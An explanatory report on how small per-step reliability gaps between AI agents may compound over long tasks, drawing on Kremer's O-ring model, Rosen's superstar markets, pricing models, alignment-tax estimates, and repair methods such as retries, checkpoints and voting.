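# Why small reliability gaps may decide which AI agents get deployed

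## What O-ring production and superstar markets mean

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages. A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Two ideas that economists developed decades before AI agents were sold bear on which agents buyers choose and what a developer gives up by making an agent safer. In O-ring production, the qualities of all the steps multiply, so one bad step can ruin the whole output. Under the superstar effect, small differences in quality tend to produce large differences in earnings when the best seller can serve a very large market.

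### Agents, steps and finished tasks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Stricter definitions vary by field. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 prominent products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and counted a system as an agent only if it could work with little oversight, break a high-level goal into parts, change its environment through tools, and cope with vague instructions. A chatbot that only talks doesn't qualify, because it changes nothing outside the conversation.

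An agent's actions divide into steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses "step" to mean the smallest unit of work in a production process. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books flights. The steps in its plan include checking the flight times, the baggage allowance and the airline's reviews, then applying any discounts, and then choosing a flight.

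Step reliability, p, is the probability that an agent gets one step right. End-to-end success is the probability that it completes the whole task correctly. If a task requires n steps to all go right, and errors at different steps are independent, end-to-end success is pⁿ. Over 100 such steps, an agent with 99% step reliability completes about 37% of its tasks, while an agent with 98% completes about 13%. Doubling the error rate per step from 1% to 2% therefore cuts the number of completed tasks by about two-thirds.

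Sinha and colleagues also use the formula to calculate how long a task can be before success falls to a chosen rate s, which is approximately ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With s at 50%, the 99% agent manages about 69 steps and the 98% agent about 34. Raising step reliability from 99% to 99.5% would increase the 69 steps to 138, while the same half-point increase would give an 80% agent only about a tenth of a step more. Under this formula, small improvements therefore have the greatest effect on agents that are already very reliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by the time a skilled person would need instead of the number of steps, and calls the result a time horizon.

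The calculation assumes, as Sinha and colleagues do for illustration only, that the agent is equally reliable at every step and never corrects itself, so a single error makes the task fail.

"Reliability" also has a wider meaning. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. It divides reliability into consistency (whether the agent behaves the same way on repeated runs), robustness (whether it copes when conditions change), predictability (whether it can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the consequences are when it does). The paper deliberately separates all four from the success rate, so an agent that fails the same task every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Step reliability is much narrower, and an agent could have a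 high p even if its few errors are disastrous.

### Kremer's O-ring model

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, but it exploded in 1986 because cold weather at the launch made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Michael Kremer (1993) used the accident to illustrate production processes in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can destroy much of the product's value. He wanted to explain why wages and productivity differ so much between rich and poor countries when their workers' skills seem to differ far less.

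In the model a firm's product requires n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, after that worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 can describe someone who does the job perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product. It can equally describe someone who always takes 5% off its value. Expected output is

E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

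where k is the firm's capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes. The product of the q's in the middle is what makes the model unusual. Halve the skill of the workers in just two of the tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, and output falls by 75%, however good everyone else is.

Kremer's results depend on both multiplication and the assumption that a firm cannot make up for low quality with quantity inside a single production chain. Two mediocre chefs, copywriters or quarterbacks do not add up to a good one. The model lets firms copy the whole process as often as they like, so a restaurant owner can open a second kitchen, but adding a second bad chef to the first kitchen does not fix its dishes.

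These assumptions imply that good workers end up working together. Suppose a product needs two tasks, and two workers have a q of 0.9 and two have a q of 0.5. Pairing like with like yields 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.06 units of output, while mixed pairs yield 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.90. A firm whose other workers rarely make mistakes loses the most from one careless colleague, so it outbids other firms for the last skilled worker. Pay therefore rises very steeply with skill. In the simplest version, without capital, the wage is proportional to qⁿ, so in a 100-task process a worker with a q of 0.99 earns 2.8 times as much as one with 0.98. This is the same ratio as for the two agents, because the formula is the same.

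What counts as one task is partly a matter of convention. Kremer gives the example of a waiter. If waiting on a table counts as a single task, the waiter's q might be 0.97. If ordering, serving and payment count separately, q is about 0.99 for each, because 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 is about 0.97. Both descriptions fit the same work. A larger n matters when it means more places where something can go wrong, as in building a car instead of a bicycle. Likewise, an agent's reliability per step means little unless we know how big the steps are.

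In Kremer's model, firms of very different quality coexist and all make zero profit, so there is no single winner. McDonald's stays in business without hiring famous chefs, as does the Paris restaurant Maxim's without hiring teenage waiters. Kremer also notes that his matching result reverses when one of a plane's two pilots is there as a backup, in which case the best arrangement pairs the strongest pilots with the weakest.

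Economists have since applied the model to AI. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, studies production in which task qualities multiply and machines can take over some tasks. Demirer and colleagues use the term "chain" for a run of steps that an AI system performs without anyone looking at the intermediate results. The probability that an attempt at the chain succeeds is the product of the step probabilities, and they explicitly link this multiplication to Kremer. Matching applies only when an agent does one part of a job and people or other software do the rest, because an agent that does every step itself has no colleagues to match with. A firm that gets the rest right 90% of the time gains nearly twice as much from a better agent as a firm that gets it right half the time.

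### Rosen's superstars

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) uses two conditions to explain why, in some occupations, a few people earn enormous sums and take most of the business even though they are only a little better than their rivals.

Superstar markets depend on two conditions. The first is that buyers do not treat several mediocre performances as a substitute for one good one. In Rosen's example, hearing a succession of mediocre singers does not add up to hearing one outstanding singer, so listeners will pay a good deal extra for the better voice. The second is that reaching a larger audience takes little extra work. A singer puts in about the same effort whether ten people listen or a thousand, and recording and broadcasting extend the audience to millions. Together, these conditions let the best singer sell to nearly everybody at a low price per listener and still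 earn a fortune.

Rosen argued that pay rises faster than talent because buyers dislike settling for second best. That preference doesn't explain why so few sellers serve so much of the market, which he attributed to technology. He used surgeons to illustrate the preference. If one surgeon saves 10% more patients than the others, most people would pay a premium of more than 10%. But a surgeon operates on one patient at a time, so the other surgeons stay busy.

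Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) applies Rosen's idea to the pay of people who build AI systems, and it offers some rough evidence that reach matters. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures it uses, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor. For truck drivers, who can drive only one truck at a time, the ratio is 1.4. Acting and trucking differ in many other ways, so the comparison fits Rosen's account but doesn't prove it.

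Agents clearly come close to meeting the condition about reach. A developer trains a model once and can then run many copies of it, and Epoch AI notes that a handful of models serve almost a billion ChatGPT users. The fit is imperfect because each run of an agent uses computing power, while an extra listener costs a radio station nothing. It is much less clear whether agents meet the condition about buyers, which depends on whether a customer can get the same result by using a weaker agent more often or checking its work more closely.

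### From reliability to market share

The argument that small reliability gaps will give one agent most of the market contains three claims, and each can be true even if the next is false.

The claim about output is that a small gap in reliability becomes a large gap in finished work, as with the 37% and 13% completion rates. This follows from arithmetic if the steps are independent, the task needs all of them and nobody repairs errors along the way, so any dispute has to be about whether real tasks meet those conditions.

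According to the claim about willingness to pay, a large gap in finished work becomes a large gap in what an agent is worth to a buyer. Even with step reliability unchanged, the size of that second gap depends largely on what a failure costs. Suppose a finished task is worth $100 and a failed attempt does no harm. An attempt by the 99% agent is then worth about $37 and an attempt by the 98% agent about $13. If every failure leaves $20 of damage to clean up, the values drop to about $24 and minus $4, and the buyer would not take the weaker agent even for free. But if an employee can fix any failed attempt for $10, the values rise to about $94 and $91, and the gap nearly disappears.

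The claim about market share is that the better agent will get most of the sales because it is worth more to buyers. Economists call a market winner-take-all when the best product gets nearly all the sales or profit even though its lead is small. Pricing can prevent that outcome. In the case where failures do no harm, the developer of the better agent could charge $24 more per attempt, which would leave buyers no reason to prefer it. The developer would make more profit on each sale, but the weaker agent would keep its customers. To take the market, the developer has to charge less than the full premium and have enough computing power to serve everyone who wants the better agent. Buyers also have to agree on which agent is better, and they may not if one is stronger at programming and another at office work.

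Kremer's model supports the claims about output and pay but not the claim about market share, which requires Rosen's condition about reach. The claims also need different evidence, since a benchmark score can measure a gap in finished work but only prices and sales figures can show its effect on a market.

### Safety cost

Safety cost is the performance, speed or money that a developer loses by adding a safety measure. Many writers call it the alignment tax or safety tax, where alignment means making an AI system do what people intend. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, separates lost performance, the expense of developing the measure, and the delay before release. Leike suggests measuring lost performance as extra computing. If the safer model needs the better of two attempts at every task to match the model without the measure, the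 tax is 100%. The tax can also be negative, because alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores.

On long tasks, a safety measure that makes each step slightly less reliable can do a developer more harm than one that makes each step slightly more expensive. A monitoring system that adds 2% to the price of every step adds 2% to the price of the whole task, however long the task is. But a measure that lowered step reliability from 99% to 98% would, on the simple formula, cut the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 13%. The competitive cost of safety is the market share or profit that the developer then loses to rivals, and its size depends on all three claims about output, willingness to pay and market share.

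People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree widely about how the market will behave. One view is that small gaps in step reliability decide which agent gets most of the business, so a safety measure that reduces performance even slightly is expensive for the developer that adopts it. Another is that retries, human checking and lower prices keep slightly weaker agents in the market, so such a measure costs the developer little. A third is that safety measures prevent the failures buyers fear most, and so help an agent get deployed at all.

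## The view that small reliability gaps decide the market and make safety costly

On a short job, few customers could tell an agent with a step reliability of 99.5% from one with 99%. People who expect small reliability gaps to decide the market argue that on long jobs the difference becomes large enough for the more reliable agent to win nearly all the sales. If so, a safety measure that made the leading agent slightly less reliable than a competitor could lose it nearly all its sales.

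### From steps to finished work

On the simple formula, which assumes independent errors and no repairs, an agent with step reliability p₁ completes p₁ⁿ of its n-step tasks and a rival with p₂ completes p₂ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the success ratio:

p₁ⁿ / p₂ⁿ = (p₁/p₂)ⁿ ≈ e^(n × (p₁ − p₂))

The approximation on the right works when both agents are close to perfect. It makes task length and gap size interchangeable, so a gap of half a percentage point over 200 steps matters as much as one of a tenth of a point over 1,000 steps.

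| Steps in the task | 99.5% agent completes | 99% agent completes | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 90% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 61% | 37% | 1.7 |
| 200 | 37% | 13% | 2.7 |
| 500 | 8% | 0.7% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 154 |

As tasks get longer, the ratio between the two agents' completion rates grows without limit, but the difference peaks at about 25 percentage points, on tasks of roughly 140 steps, and then shrinks. Over 1,000 steps the better agent is 154 times as likely to finish, yet it fails more than 99 times in 100, so hardly anyone would hire either agent. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks near the limit of what the better agent can do. As agents improve, that limit moves to longer tasks, where smaller gaps have the same effect. For example, two agents with step reliabilities of 99.95% and 99.9% would complete about 37% and 14% of tasks with 2,000 steps.

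At a chosen success rate s, the longest task an agent can manage is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, found by solving pⁿ = s for n. This length has no upper limit as p approaches 1. For a 50% success rate and a p close to 1, it is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. An agent with 99% step reliability manages 69 steps, one with 99.9% manages 693, and one with 99.99% manages 6,931. Requiring 80% success shortens these tasks to 22, 223 and 2,231 steps, but the ratios between them stay the same. At any required success rate, halving an agent's error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks it can handle.

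Sinha and colleagues use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can falsely suggest that progress is slowing. For an agent's 50% horizon to double from 64 steps to 128 and then to 256, its step reliability has to rise from 98.9% to 99.5% and then to 99.7%. The second doubling needs only about half the gain of the first. On a test of 1,000 single steps, the agents with horizons of 128 and 256 steps would make about five and three errors respectively, a difference that chance could easily hide. Sinha and colleagues add that employers often pay people for their time. If an agent's economic value also depends on the length of the tasks it can complete, short tests understate what a better model is worth. Their evidence does not establish that condition, because it concerns what models can do and not what buyers pay.

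Reliability gaps can also widen when an agent has to repeat the same job. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave AI models 507 business workflows, such as processing a refund or changing a hotel booking, and had each model attempt every workflow 20 times. An attempt passed only if it met every condition, including leaving unrelated records alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 passed 57.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. But Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the workflows, compared with only 17.6% for Kimi-K3, a ratio of 2.7. A company that wants to automate refunds is likely to care more about the second comparison, since similar requests arrive every day.

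These results do not follow the simple formula. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every workflow, it would pass 20 times in a row only about 3 times in 10,000. It did far better because it never failed on nearly half of the workflows and passed about 36% of the time on the rest. Kimi-K3 spread its failures over many more workflows. So the wide gap on repeated work came largely from a difference in consistency, which the average success rates mostly did not show.

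### What each finished task costs

A higher success rate matters to a buyer partly because failed attempts cost money. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measure this by dividing the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average, so each success costs four times as much as an attempt. Their attempt cost covers running the model. A buyer who has to find out whether the work is right must also pay for checking:

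cost per success = (cost of running + cost of checking) / success rate

Suppose the 99.5% and 99% agents each cost $20 per attempt to run, and having an employee check the result costs another $30. On a 200-step task, where the agents succeed 37% and 13% of the time, each success costs $136 with the better agent and $373 with the weaker one. Even if the weaker agent were free, the buyer would still pay for the checks, and each success would cost $224. Its developer would have to pay customers about $12 per attempt to match the better agent's cost per success.

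On a 10-step task with the same step reliabilities, the stronger agent costs $53 and the weaker one $55, and a 12% discount on the weaker agent's running price makes up the difference. With these prices, the weaker agent can compete by charging less on tasks of up to about 100 steps, but on longer tasks no price above zero is low enough.

This result depends on the cost of checking, which the developer of the weaker agent cannot discount. If a check cost $3 instead of $30, the weaker agent could compete on tasks of up to about 400 steps. If checks were free, a large enough discount would always make the weaker agent competitive, although on a 200-step task it would have to be about 63%. The argument is therefore strongest for long tasks whose results take skilled people a long time to check, such as a legal review or a large change to a company's software. It assumes that the check catches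 every failure and that a failed attempt does no other damage. Failures that go undetected or do harm would usually put the weaker agent at a greater disadvantage, because it fails more often.

Erol and colleagues also compare the cost of using a model with the cost of hiring a human expert. If a person would do the 200-step task for $200, a company would save money by switching to the better agent at $136 per success, but would not use the weaker agent even for free. A small gap in step reliability can therefore decide whether an agent has any customers for a task, as well as how it compares with its rivals.

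Tests by Erol and colleagues on models from 2024 and early 2025 provide some support for this pattern. With a human expert available as the alternative, the expected cost of a correct answer to a problem from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, was $2.03 using OpenAI's o3-mini, the stronger model, and $14.67 using GPT-4o mini. For adding two-digit numbers, however, GPT-4o mini was about 20 times cheaper than o3-mini. These problems differ in difficulty rather than in number of steps, so they support the argument only by analogy.

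### One check for a longer chain

A buyer can also reorganise work around a better agent. In the model that Demirer and colleagues developed, a worker checks only the end of a chain of AI steps, and the chain runs again until it succeeds. The expected amount of the worker's time is

time for one check / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the AI system's probability of getting one step right. Adding a step to the chain requires no extra check. It only makes each attempt more likely to fail.

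This can make it worthwhile to give an AI system work that it does badly. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, at which the AI system succeeds 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. On its own, the middle step should go to a person, who can do it in 6 units of time, while the AI system would need about 12 units of a worker's prompting and checking. But if the AI system does all three steps, the worker only has to check the last one, and the whole job takes 15.6 units of human time. Assigning each step separately to whichever of the two requires less human time takes 35.4 units. Using the AI system throughout saves time, even though it succeeds on only about a quarter of its attempts, because a person would otherwise spend 25 units on the first step.

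Another of their examples shows why a small gain in quality can matter a great deal. A product needs an easy step and a hard step, and the AI system's quality is measured from 0 to 1. When quality is below 0.50, the firm does both steps by hand. From 0.50 to about 0.92, it uses AI for the easy step only. Above that, it has the AI do both steps in sequence. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.92 saves about 1% of workers' time, because the work stays organised as before. Going from 0.92 to 0.95 saves more than a quarter, because the firm hands over the hard step too. If it had kept using AI for the easy step only, going from 0.90 to 0.95 would have saved only about 2%.

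Demirer and colleagues model one AI technology and no competing sellers, so applying their results to a market is an inference. If one agent is just above a threshold and its rival is just below, a firm that buys the better agent can organise its work differently, so the two agents are worth very different amounts to it. But two agents on the same side of a threshold may be worth almost the same. Thresholds therefore make small gaps matter more for some buyers and less for others, depending on how their work is arranged.

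If running an agent is free and every check costs the same, the cheapest interval between checks is about one divided by the error rate per step. That is 200 steps for the 99.5% agent and 100 for the 99% agent, so the weaker agent needs twice as many checks. On the 200-step task, adding a $30 check halfway through and repeating only the half that failed would reduce the weaker agent's cost per success from $373 to $219. Even if the weaker agent were free to run, each success would cost $164, compared with $136 for the better agent with a single check.

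Demirer and colleagues simplify their model in two ways that favour long chains. They assume that checking a long chain takes no more time than checking its last step, and that running the AI system costs the firm nothing extra. They write that chaining would still save effort if each added step made the check a little longer, provided that the extra checking took less effort than doing the step separately. They also found that, in a range of occupations and business processes, the steps people already give to AI sit next to each other more often than they would by chance, as we would expect if firms chain steps together. This finding provides little evidence about whether firms switch at sharp thresholds, or about which developer they buy from.

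### How a slightly better model can take every sale

The developer of a weaker agent can cut its price, so the argument also depends on how developers set prices. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) models this, although the AI in its model assists workers and does not act alone.

Each worker in the economic model has a skill between 0 and 1, the share of problems they can solve. An AI model has a capability on the same scale and raises everyone below that level up to it. With an AI model of capability 0.60, workers with skills of 0.20 and 0.50 both solve 60% of problems, while a worker with a skill of 0.70 gains nothing. Workers buy the AI model if the improvement is worth more to them than the subscription price. If two rival AI models could both help a group of workers, everyone in that group prefers the same one, because they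 all compare the models by capability minus price.

Suppose one developer's model has a capability of 0.62, its rival's has 0.60, and serving a customer costs either developer 0.05. The rival can't charge less than 0.05 without losing money, so its customers get a net result of at most 0.55. The leader can charge just under 0.07 and still offer a slightly better deal. Every worker with a skill below 0.55 then buys from the leader, more skilled workers buy nothing, and the rival has no customers. In this model any lead is enough to win these sales, but the leader's profit depends on the size of the lead. A lead of 0.04 instead of 0.02 would bring in the same customers and twice the profit from each.

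He and colleagues also show that a tie is unlikely to last. Two developers with equal models cut their prices to cost, which leaves them nothing to pay for training. Either developer can then take the whole market at a small margin by improving its model slightly, and it has a reason to do so whenever the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost of training.

The assumption that AI only assists workers is important here. He and colleagues justify it on the grounds that current language models lack the agency for autonomous production and that an AI system cannot bear legal responsibility for its mistakes. An agent that completes a 200-step task on its own does not fit the claim about agency, though the point about responsibility still applies. Their explanation of why everyone chooses the same model also applies only when AI assists workers, since it depends on AI lifting all less-skilled workers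 to the same level.

The pricing argument also applies to agents that work alone, provided that all buyers have the same kind of task. Take the 200-step task with $30 checks again, and suppose that running either agent costs its developer $5 per attempt. If the developer of the 99% agent sells at cost, its customers pay $261 per success, including checks. The developer of the 99.5% agent can charge nearly $66 per attempt, a margin of about $61, and still be cheaper per success. On a 10-step task it could charge only about $7, a margin of less than $2. The better agent wins every sale in both cases, but its lead is worth far more on the long task. This extends the model of He and colleagues, who do not prove this result.

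One developer can win everywhere only if buyers also agree on which model is best. The paper by He and colleagues places all models on a single scale of capability, but the workflow tests by Li and colleagues fit that assumption poorly. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate overall, but Kimi-K3 was best at retail tasks with 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was best at bookings with 68%, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 5. Each field could still have its own winner, but that is a weaker conclusion, because a developer that lost its lead in one field could keep its customers in the others.

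He and colleagues relax the assumption that AI brings all less-skilled workers to the same level. If a more capable model helps skilled workers less than unskilled ones, the leader can still drive out an inferior rival with a single model. If it helps skilled workers more, the leader may also need to sell a cheap, weaker version to keep rivals out. Their proof for that second case adds several conditions, including that training a leading model costs more than any newcomer could earn by overtaking the leader. By the same calculation, the leader could not earn back the cost of its own model. The proof therefore assumes that someone has already paid to train a leading model, without explaining why they did.

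A market can also end up with few sellers for a reason that does not depend on how buyers respond to quality. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model has a very large fixed cost, and the necessary data, computing power and talent are scarce. A developer with more customers can spread the cost of training over more sales. In He and colleagues' numerical examples, a single seller also trains a more capable model when its market is larger. Together, these arguments suggest that a small lead could grow, because the developer that wins today's sales can afford more training for its next model.

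### What a safety measure costs in market share

In He and colleagues' model, the effect of a safety measure depends on whether it changes which developer is ahead. A leader with an advantage of 0.02 could adopt a measure that reduces its AI's capability by 0.01, keep all its customers and lose half its margin. If the measure reduced capability by 0.03, the leader would lose every customer. Real buyers are unlikely to switch all at once, since they have different needs and imperfect information.

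Economists often describe a more gradual response with a logit model. For two agents with end-to-end success rates P₁ and P₂ and equal prices, the market share of the first agent is

s = P₁^β / (P₁^β + P₂^β)

The number β measures how sensitive the market is to performance. If β is 0, buyers ignore success rates and the agents split the market equally. If β is 1, an agent that completes twice as many tasks gets twice as many sales. If β is 10, it gets about 1,000 times as many. As β rises further, the market approaches the all-or-nothing result of He and colleagues.

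Now let one developer add a safety measure that lowers its agent's step reliability by a small amount, ε. The logarithm of its end-to-end success rate, which is n × ln(p), falls by about n × ε. In a logit model, share changes by β × s × (1 − s) for each unit of change in that logarithm. The developer therefore loses about

β × n × ε × s × (1 − s)

of the market. This formula for the competitive cost of safety is accurate only when the loss is small. For larger losses the shares have to come from the full logit equation.

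Suppose the two agents start with equal shares, tasks have 200 steps, and the measure lowers step reliability by 0.1 percentage points. If β is 1, the developer's share falls from 50% to 45%. If β is 10, it falls to 12%. The table below gives the developer's share in some other cases.

| Market sensitivity (β) | 10-step tasks | 200-step tasks | 1,000-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.8% | 45% | 27% |
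| 3 | 49% | 35% | 5% |
| 10 | 48% | 12% | less than 0.01% |

This calculation is illustrative. It assumes values of β rather than estimating them from sales of agents, and the result depends heavily on those values. It also holds prices fixed and assumes that every buyer has tasks of the same length. The measure would have little effect on a developer whose customers mostly give their agents 10-step jobs.

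Still, losing even a tenth of a percentage point of per-step reliability to a safety measure could be a reason to worry. For an agent that starts at 99.5%, that loss reduces the success rate on 200-step tasks from 37% to 30%. By the method Jan Leike suggested for measuring an alignment tax, the safer agent needs about 22% more attempts to finish the same amount of work, compared with about 1% more on 10-step tasks. Lowering the price would help, but if each run costs $20 and each check costs $30, the developer would have to cut the run price by 46% to bring the cost per success on the 200-step task back to $136.

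The formula also has two consequences that do not depend on the value of β. First, a developer loses the most share from a safety measure when it is level with its rivals, because s × (1 − s) is largest when s is one half. With β at 1, a developer with 90% of the market loses about 2 percentage points from the same measure on 200-step tasks, while a developer with half the market loses 5. Second, if the rival adopts a measure with the same effect, the success ratio does not change and neither developer loses share to the other. On this view, a developer loses share mostly by acting alone, which gives close competitors a reason to wait for each other.

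How much a safety measure lowers an agent's overall reliability also depends on how many steps it affects. A monitoring system that reads every action and blocks suspicious ones affects every step. If it wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000, and each wrong block ends the task, it lowers step reliability by about 0.1 percentage points, as in the example. Training an agent to stop more often when an instruction is ambiguous could have a similar effect. So could strict limits on the files, websites and tools an agent may use, at least on steps where it needs something the limits rule out.

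Other measures affect only a few steps. A company might require a person to approve payments and deletions, which could be 2 of a task's 200 steps. If the approver wrongly refused 1% of the time, a developer with half the market would lose only about half a percentage point of share at a β of 1. A filter that screens requests before the agent starts, and wrongly rejects 1% of them, would reduce that developer's share by about a quarter of a point, however long the task is. Monitoring that records actions for later review, without blocking any, need not lower step reliability, although it adds to the running cost.

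Testing a model before release, protecting it from theft and reporting incidents do not change how the agent carries out a task either, but they cost money and staff time and can delay a release. In a fast-moving market, a delay can have much the same effect as a loss of reliability. In 2025 METR reported that the length of software tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months. Under the simple formula, the error rate per step therefore halves every seven months. A developer that always releases a month later than an otherwise equal rival would then have an error rate about 10% higher, for example 0.55% instead of 0.50%. On 200-step tasks, its share would be about 47% if β is 1 and 26% if β is 10.

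## The view that gaps can be repaired or offset by price

The completion rates of 37% and 13% over 200 steps assume that nobody checks an agent's work until the end and that the agent never retries a step. People who think weaker agents will keep their customers doubt that many buyers will use agents this way. They think Kremer's assumption that quantity cannot make up for low quality fails for software. A buyer can have an agent repeat a step, run several cheap copies and compare their answers, or have a program test each result before the next step begins. If these methods let a weaker agent replace a stronger one, buyers will pay only a small premium for the stronger one, and a developer that has fallen slightly behind, whether through weaker engineering or by adding a safety measure, can keep selling by charging less.

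### Retries and automatic tests

Suppose a program checks every step before the agent goes on. For a coding agent, it could run a set of tests on the new code. For a booking agent, it could compare the date on the reservation with the date the customer gave. The checker catches a share d of the agent's errors, and after each catch the agent tries the step once more. A step then succeeds if the first try is right, or if the first try is wrong, the checker notices and the second try is right:

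repaired step reliability = p + (1 − p) × d × p

If the checker catches 90% of errors, step reliability rises from 99.5% to 99.95% for the stronger agent and from 99% to 99.89% for the weaker one. On 200-step tasks, the stronger agent then completes about 90% and the weaker one about 80%, and the ratio between their completion rates falls from 2.7 to 1.1.

Retries cost almost nothing, because even the 99% agent repeats only about two steps in 200. Allowing unlimited retries would raise its success rate only from 80% to 82%, since most of the remaining failures come from errors that the checker missed. Improving the checker would help more. If it caught 96% of errors instead of 90%, the weaker agent would match the stronger one, so a buyer can pay for either a better agent or better tests.

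Repair also lets the weaker agent compete on price in 200-step tasks. If an attempt again costs $20 to run and $30 to check at the end, and the automatic checks cost almost nothing, a 27% discount on the running price is enough.

A buyer for whom failures are expensive has less reason to accept that discount. Without repair, the two agents fail 63% and 87% of the time, so the weaker agent fails 1.4 times as often as the stronger one. With repair, they fail 10% and 20% of the time, so the weaker agent fails twice as often, even though both fail much less.

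These figures also assume that errors are independent, the checker never raises a false alarm and the agent can undo a wrong action. The table shows the effect of relaxing each assumption separately.

| 200-step task | 99.5% agent completes | 99% agent completes | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 37% | 13% | 2.7 |
| Repair, all assumptions hold | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Checker rejects 5% of correct steps | 86% | 73% | 1.2 |
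| Ten of the steps cannot be undone | 86% | 74% | 1.2 |
| Half of all retries repeat the mistake | 58% | 33% | 1.7 |

When a checker wrongly flags correct work, the agent discards it and makes a new attempt that may be wrong. A retry cannot fix a step that cannot be undone, such as sending a payment, although a checker can avoid this problem by reviewing the payment order before it is sent. Repeated mistakes matter most, because a retry helps little when an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction the same way again, as it often will.

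### Checkpoints

Some work has no test for each step, but a buyer can still check it at intervals and save a copy each time it passes. If the next stretch goes wrong, the agent returns to the saved copy instead of starting again. With a perfect check every b steps, an agent that repeats each stretch until it passes needs on average

n / pᵇ

steps to finish a task of n steps. The ratio between the two agents' workloads is then (p₁/p₂)ᵇ, which depends on the distance between checkpoints and no longer on the length of the task.

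If the only check comes at the end of a 200-step task, the 99.5% agent runs about 545 steps for each finished task and the 99% agent about 1,493. With a checkpoint every 20 steps, they run about 221 and 245 steps, respectively. The weaker agent does 11% more work, which a price about 10% lower per step offsets. This holds only if the checks are perfect. An error that one checkpoint misses stays in the work, and longer tasks have more checkpoints that can miss errors.

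### Voting and the million-step experiment

A buyer can sometimes find errors without any test, by running several copies of an agent on the same step and comparing their answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a rule under which copies keep answering until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then wins with probability

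1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

This approaches 1 as k grows, if p is above one half. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) answers, which is slightly more than k for a reliable agent.

When an answer needs a lead of two votes to be accepted, the agent that is 99.5% reliable per step completes 99.5% of its 200-step tasks, and the 99% agent completes 98%. Counting failed attempts, the weaker agent produces about 417 answers per finished task and the stronger one about 406, so a 3% discount on the weaker agent makes their running costs equal. A single copy of the stronger agent, without voting, would need 545 answers. At the same price per answer, voting copies of the weaker agent are therefore cheaper in this example than a single copy of the stronger one.

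Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counted as failure. In earlier experiments, the best reasoning models of 2025 usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves, but almost always failed with more.

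Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle into single moves. Each call gave the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system accepted an answer only once it led the others by three votes. It also discarded any response that was very long or in the wrong format, because such responses were more likely to contain mistakes. The system completed all the moves without an error.

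The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model OpenAI had released earlier that year. A stronger reasoning model, o3-mini, made fewer mistakes per move, but the team estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would finish the whole puzzle for thousands of dollars less. This is the clearest example of voting among copies of a cheap model replacing a better one. But a low price is not enough by itself. GPT-4.1 nano cost less per word than GPT-4.1 mini, but it made so many more mistakes that the extra votes would have cost more than the lower price saved.

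Even here, errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. This happened much more often until the system began to discard suspicious responses. One move also needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason.

Few real tasks divide as neatly as this puzzle. Its rules never change, a short description of the disks contains all the information needed for the next move, and every prompt included the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can also solve it. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a known plan, and they leave open how far the method extends to tasks where the model must devise the plan. Two copies of a model asked to write a contract clause will also rarely use the same words, so a person or another model has to judge whether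 the versions agree.

Voting loses most of its advantage if a buyer can compare only finished work. Two long results will seldom match unless both are entirely correct, so under the paper's cost formula, voting on complete 200-step results instead of single steps multiplies the cost by 2.7 for the 99.5% agent and by 7.4 for the 99% agent. The weaker agent then costs 2.7 times as much as the stronger one, the same ratio as without any repair.

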